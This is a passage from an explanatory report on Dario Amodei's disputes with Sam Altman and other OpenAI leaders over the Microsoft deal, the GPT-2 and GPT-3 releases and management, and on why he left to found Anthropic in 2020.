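The two accounts agree that Amodei did not vote in favour, but they differ on whether he voted against or abstained. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time that record him voting against. They report that a lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent might invite an investigation into the new structure, and that the official record listed him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it has produced minutes that list an abstention. The minutes can't settle the question,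 because the accusation is that they are wrong.

### Microsoft's billion

Amodei helped win the Microsoft investment that he later quarrelled over. Hao writes that by early 2019, Bill Gates was the only person at Microsoft whom OpenAI still needed to win over. Gates had little interest in video games or robot hands and wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about them. In April, OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei helped make the pitch to Gates.

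Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, roughly seven times what OpenAI had raised in donations. OpenAI would run its work on Microsoft's cloud computers, and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Hao reports that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 specialized chips and that Amodei wanted to use them all at once for GPT-3, at a time when people considered a model large if it had been trained on a few dozen.

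A former OpenAI executive told The Information that the safety team's fear that GPT-3 would reach AGI had held up the investment for months. The executive compared the team to a priesthood. This is only one person's account, and the delay had evidently annoyed them.

The fiercest argument was about the merge-and-assist clause. Farrow and Marantz report that in the spring Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the clause at the top, and that Altman agreed to protect the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger.

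Such a veto would take away most of the clause's force. The surest way for OpenAI to assist a rival would be to join it, bringing its researchers, models and computers. If Microsoft could forbid that, OpenAI could keep its promise only with the consent of an investor that stood to lose money. Amodei later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". A figure below a hundred seems right, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing or shared its safety research without merging with anyone.

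The accounts of what Altman did differ:

| Who reports it | What Altman did | What Amodei did |
|---|---|---|
| Farrow and Marantz | agreed to protect the clause, then denied that the contrary provision existed | read the provision aloud and had a colleague confirm it to Altman |
| Roose, as 龙 summarizes him | told Amodei that Microsoft had refused to give up its veto | concluded that Altman had given in to close the deal, or had never asked, and then lied |
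| Hao | promised Microsoft access to more technology than colleagues had understood | was stunned, with others, when he learned how much |

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he doesn't remember the confrontation over the provision.

The first two versions are hard to reconcile, because Altman couldn't deny that the provision existed while also explaining that Microsoft had insisted on it. He could have denied it first and blamed Microsoft after hearing the text, but neither account describes that sequence. Both also depend heavily on Amodei, through his notes or through people who shared his view. The contract would show what Microsoft got, and Microsoft's negotiators would know whether Altman ever asked them to give up the veto.

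In Hao's version, some of Amodei's colleagues had a different worry, which doesn't depend on whether Altman lied. They feared that OpenAI had promised so much that it would struggle to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI was also divided over how much to publish. According to 凤凰网, Amodei began pressing in 2018 for OpenAI to check papers for *information hazards* before publishing them. An information hazard is knowledge that can do harm simply because people have it, such as news of a breakthrough that shows a rival state where to look. He also worried that foreign governments would break into OpenAI's systems. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printed copies. His teams closed many of their code repositories and Slack channels to the rest of the staff, who were used to seeing everything. The charter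 gave him some support, since OpenAI had written in it that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

GPT-2 made the argument public. Many colleagues found the model crude, and OpenAI called its reading comprehension "rudimentary" in the announcement. Amodei recalled in a 2023 podcast that he had been alarmed by what it might lead to and didn't know whether he was crazy or ahead of everyone else.

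When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, in a post that Amodei co-signed, it released only a small version and kept back the full one. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. Larger versions followed as OpenAI watched for misuse:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
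| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and enjoying the publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI withheld the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

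When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay was pointless. Cornell researchers working with OpenAI found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Still, the gap in credibility was modest, and OpenAI had described the staged release partly as practice for more powerful models.

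### Selling GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private trial that let approved customers send text to GPT-3 and receive its answers, instead of releasing the model for download. It began charging in the autumn. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself.

OpenAI defended selling access partly on safety grounds. It said the income would pay for research, including safety research, and that it could cut off a customer who misused the interface, which it couldn't do once people had downloaded a model. Later experience supports another part of the case, that developers learn from limited use. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had worried a good deal about political disinformation, but that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

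During the trial, Amodei and Altman quarreled over who was getting access. According to 龙, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and Altman sent him one. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. The longer list doesn't prove deceit, because customers are added during a trial and it may have been compiled later. Altman also proposed giving access to the rapper Kanye West, and Clark stopped it. The proposal was minor, but it shows that one executive could offer access on his own and that another had to stop him.

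### Was he against commerce?

龙 writes that Amodei disliked OpenAI's turn to business because OpenAI had promised to work free of the need for financial returns. But a general objection to business doesn't fit what he did. He pitched the Microsoft deal, and he needed Microsoft's machines for GPT-3. His rejected human rights rule would have limited which companies and governments OpenAI could supply with AGI, but it assumed that OpenAI would supply some of them. In a long memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote that the ideal AI company would be 75 per cent devoted to the public good and 25 per cent to the market.

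His objections were narrower. He didn't want rival powers bidding for AGI, or an investor able to block the merge-and-assist clause. He also wanted a delay between building a model and selling it. Hao writes that after GPT-2, Amodei argued for enlarging the language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, to give OpenAI a lead and time to make the model safe. Some researchers wanted to scale up more gradually.

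The plan's weakness was that it depended on others not following. Amodei's team published its scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, which gave competitors much of the information they needed. Hao reports that the launch of the interface in June then drew new interest from across the industry and helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. Selling access probably shortened OpenAI's lead, as Amodei feared, but his team's papers probably shortened it too.

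It is harder to say who should have made these decisions. Amodei did not trust Altman and Brockman to choose the customers and the terms, and the disputed provision gave him some reason not to. Yet seven people who worked with him told The Information that as head of safety he kept trying to gain more control over the technology. His reviews and closed channels gave his own team more of the decisions, and colleagues outside it could check his judgment no better than he could check Altman's.

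## Why did Amodei leave at the end of 2020?

Amodei resigned about a year after a promotion and seven months after his team published GPT-3. By then he had spent three years fighting Altman and Brockman over strategy, most bitterly over the Countries plan and Microsoft's right to block a merger. He had also come to distrust them as managers, beginning with a round of dismissals.

### Dismissals and promises

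In 2017 OpenAI had about 60 employees, and Universe, an early project to train agents to play games and use computers as people do, was failing. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and their contributions. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the staff then lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic. According to Hagey and Jin's account in To Vima, Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

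When Musk left early in 2018, Altman took charge. He and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the dismissals. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Soon afterwards, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

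All three men confirm that this arrangement existed but disagree about what it was. Farrow and Marantz, in a passage quoted by thezvi, call it a secret deal in which Altman became chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes this and says he took the job only because people asked him to. Brockman says Altman made the offer informally and unprompted, that the offer was "purely altruistic", and that he and Sutskever objected to it.

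Altman could technically keep both promises, since being able to remove a boss is not the same as being the boss. But a chief executive has good reason to please two colleagues who can dismiss him, and Amodei had wanted to limit those colleagues' power. VandeHei reports that countless former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things, and for Amodei these promises were an early example.

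### Who could work on language models

The next fight was over Alec Radford's language models. Brockman wanted to join the project, but Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved at all. Brockman went to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with Radford, and she refused too. When Altman asked her whether they could make it work, she offered to give up her post rather than take Brockman on.

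At a staff meeting Amodei then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that senior executives were using his preferences in their own dispute. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

Hagey and Jin mention no safety reason for shutting Brockman out. They describe a fight, which Amodei won, over who would control the most promising research at OpenAI.

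Amodei also felt that he got too little credit, and he told people that Altman played down his part in OpenAI's work. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama, and he was angry that nobody had told him.

In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed and emailed the board the terms in November. Amodei would report directly to Altman and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when others wanted to pursue them, a condition that suggests there had already been complaints.

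### The accusation of plotting

A few months later Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela into a conference room and accused them of working against him. In Hagey and Jin's version, he said they had been encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and that he had heard this from another top executive. The Amodeis denied it. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

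Farrow and Marantz tell much the same story, partly from Amodei's notes, but in their version Altman made a graver charge, saying he had it on "good authority" that the two were plotting a coup. A person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied saying this, and Daniela answered, "You just said that." Altman told the New Yorker that this wasn't quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

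Complaining to a board about a chief executive is normal for senior staff, since the board's job is to supervise him, and it is different from a coup. Altman had some reason to worry about the Amodeis' influence on the board, because Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was a member. But if the named informant denied the story to his face, Altman had no evidence left to offer, and neither published version contains any.

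By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown it beforehand to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

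### Terms for staying and terms for leaving

Amodei had been thinking about leaving since 2019. That year, according to 量子位's summary of Roose's reporting, he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could well override it. He considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, the physicist who had helped lead the work on scaling laws, suggested that if Amodei wasn't happy with any existing laboratory, he could start one with the colleagues who cared most about safety.

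In 2020 Amodei and six others set up a private Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. They used the channel to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many processors they would need.

Meanwhile Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying. Roose reports that the most important was that the safety team, which Amodei led, could veto the release of any new product. 龙, also summarizing Roose, adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. Hagey and Jin report different terms. They write that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

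These accounts are compatible, since Amodei may have stressed different demands at different times. The demand to report to the board is significant because he had accepted a promotion in November 2019 that included reporting directly to Altman, and by late 2020 he wouldn't work under Altman at all.

In his memo from those last weeks, Amodei contrasted two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with AGI's dangers and opportunities. His ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

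Once it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over what people on both sides called "the divorce". According to 量子位 and 龙, the parties agreed that:

- the new company could recruit OpenAI employees for a few weeks, and would then leave them alone for a year;
- the departing group could take some internal research documents;
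- neither side would disparage the other in public.

OpenAI thus accepted losing some staff immediately in exchange for a year of protection from further recruiting. The few weeks of unrestricted recruiting were very valuable to the founders, because hardly anyone outside their own teams had trained a model as large as GPT-3.

### The December meeting

In December 2020, Altman opened an all-staff video meeting with the usual research news, then handed over to Amodei, who calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation devoted to safety. Staff filled the chat with exclamation marks and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Jack Clark typed "I love you all". OpenAI then removed the seven from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

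Companies often cut off access immediately when people leave for a competitor, and these seven had already negotiated their exit, so the cutoff Roose describes so dramatically was probably routine. A few hours later they held their first meeting as a new company. They had wanted to call it Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control it, but somebody else owned the web address, so they settled on Anthropic.

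Both sides were gracious in public. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving, credited him with setting the direction of research alongside Sutskever, and wished him well. It said that he and "a handful" of colleagues planned a project that would probably do less product development and more research. It also announced that Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the GPT-3 interface, would be responsible for research, products and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job. She said that putting models into everyday products was a way to gain experience with safe deployment.

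Amodei had asked for a safety team that could overrule the people launching products. OpenAI instead put one executive in charge of both, which meant she would have to weigh safety against sales herself.

The seven founders were Dario and Daniela Amodei; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had jointly led the scaling-law research; Tom Brown, who had helped build and train GPT-3; Jack Clark, the policy director; and Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks. Published counts of the departures vary because they cover different groups. Roose counts the seven who resigned together. Hagey and Jin write that the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" had left within weeks, a number that probably includes people the founders recruited under the agreement. OpenAI's "handful" fits the founders, and also suited a company that didn't want to advertise how many people it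 was losing.

### Four explanations

The usual explanation is that Amodei left over safety, and the 2019 email, the demand for a veto and the choice of colleagues are good evidence for it. But he had stayed through disputes at least as serious, including the Countries plan and the Microsoft provision, which he found a year and a half before he left. Altman's refusal of the veto is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most chief executives would hesitate to let one department stop any product, and Amodei himself expected him to refuse.

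Amodei now puts more weight on distrust. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that the two sides had disagreed about safety but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he could not stay because he felt that the people in charge were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed. His notes from OpenAI already contain the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", which suggests that he felt this distrust at the time.

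Others who were not Amodei's allies came to similar conclusions. Sutskever had never been a close friend of his. Murati had clashed with Daniela Amodei, according to 量子位, and gained a bigger job when the group left. Fortune (2025), drawing on Hao's reporting, writes that in 2023 Murati told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and that Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button". Neither had a rival company to promote at the time. In Altman's favour, Farrow and Marantz found an accumulation of smaller alleged deceptions in Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos, but no single damning document. A large part of the staff also revolted in support of Altman when the board fired him in 2023.

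Hagey and Jin add the desire for power and credit as motives. Concern for humanity alone can hardly explain the Obama meeting, the promise of equal publicity and the struggle over the language project. The Decoder, citing Hagey, also reports that Amodei repeatedly felt left out, but it traces the conflict to real differences over caution and speed. If Amodei had mainly wanted to be in charge, however, he would not have considered joining DeepMind in 2019. Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory and Google owned it, and Amodei would have had less power there than at OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that he has known Hassabis for 15 years and that Hassabis is one of the people in the industry he trusts.

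In the least flattering explanation, some people at OpenAI describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and good at presenting that hunger as virtue. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei could win any argument by saying OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, which made anyone who objected seem not to care about safety. Other teams also found his circle's jargon maddening.

The complaint about his manner is believable, and it fits what former colleagues told The Information about his efforts to control the technology. But it doesn't show that he was insincere, because people who really believe that a mistake could be catastrophic also talk this way and annoy others.

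His demands don't settle whether he was motivated by safety or power, because a veto for a safety team that he led would have made OpenAI more cautious and given him more power. Hao comes closest to explaining why the two motives are hard to separate. She writes in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei thought Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear could endanger humanity, and so was more than ordinary executive scheming. If AGI will be as powerful as Amodei expected, the honesty of whoever controls it is a safety question, but controlling it yourself also becomes very attractive.

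Distrust of Altman therefore looks like the deciding cause. It explains why a promotion Amodei had wanted no longer satisfied him a year later, and why he asked to bypass Altman rather than for a different policy. The safety disputes made the distrust seem urgent, and the slights probably made it worse.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's public account of why he left has grown harsher over time. According to the remarks OpenAI published from the December 2020 meeting, he thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work and told his colleagues, "We share the same goal". In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders had not seemed to take the consequences of scaling seriously, for reasons he wouldn't go into. In June 2026 he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior", without naming anyone in that answer.

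Amodei's kind words in 2020 are poor evidence of what he thought, since he had just agreed not to criticize OpenAI in public. Roose reports that he privately regarded Altman as a two-faced manipulator and OpenAI as a farce run by people without integrity. So the main change since then is in what he is willing to say publicly.

The later statements also call for caution. By 2026 Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors, and Hagey and Jin report that its staff had an internal strategy of presenting it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Saying that Amodei left because people were dishonest suits that strategy better than saying he left over disputes such as who got to meet Obama. Some people at Anthropic also find his feelings about Altman excessive. According to the profile translated by 凤凰网, they joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online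 nickname.

### How different was Anthropic?

Hao thinks the split was more about style than substance, according to expanding.mind's *Empire of AI*, a summary of her book. In her words, the two camps were "preaching from the same bible". She grants that Anthropic's founders disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the chance that AI could devastate civilization. But as she describes it, Amodei was cautious about releasing AI, not about developing it, so both companies would still race to build the same thing.

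Amodei calls the years since 2020 "almost a side-by-side experiment" and thinks Anthropic has done well in it. He gave CFR several examples besides the delay of the first Claude model. Anthropic funded and published Olah's research on the inner workings of models during roughly four years when the research had no commercial value. The company developed "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow a written set of principles instead of relying only on people's ratings, so anyone can read what the model is supposed to do. It was also the first company with a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add stricter security and release measures as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Other companies published similar policies within months.

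These are real differences, and at least the interpretability research cost money that a purely commercial company might have spent elsewhere. But they don't answer Hao's main objection, because she questions whether a few companies should be building AGI at all, and Amodei describes a more careful way of doing it. His success in getting rivals to copy Anthropic's scaling policy also makes the company less different from them.

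Growth has also narrowed it. The founders had planned a lab of about 50 people and guessed that AGI would cost around $10 billion. By the winter of 2025 Anthropic had several thousand employees, and within five years of leaving OpenAI the Amodeis were lining up banks to take Anthropic public before Altman could take OpenAI public.
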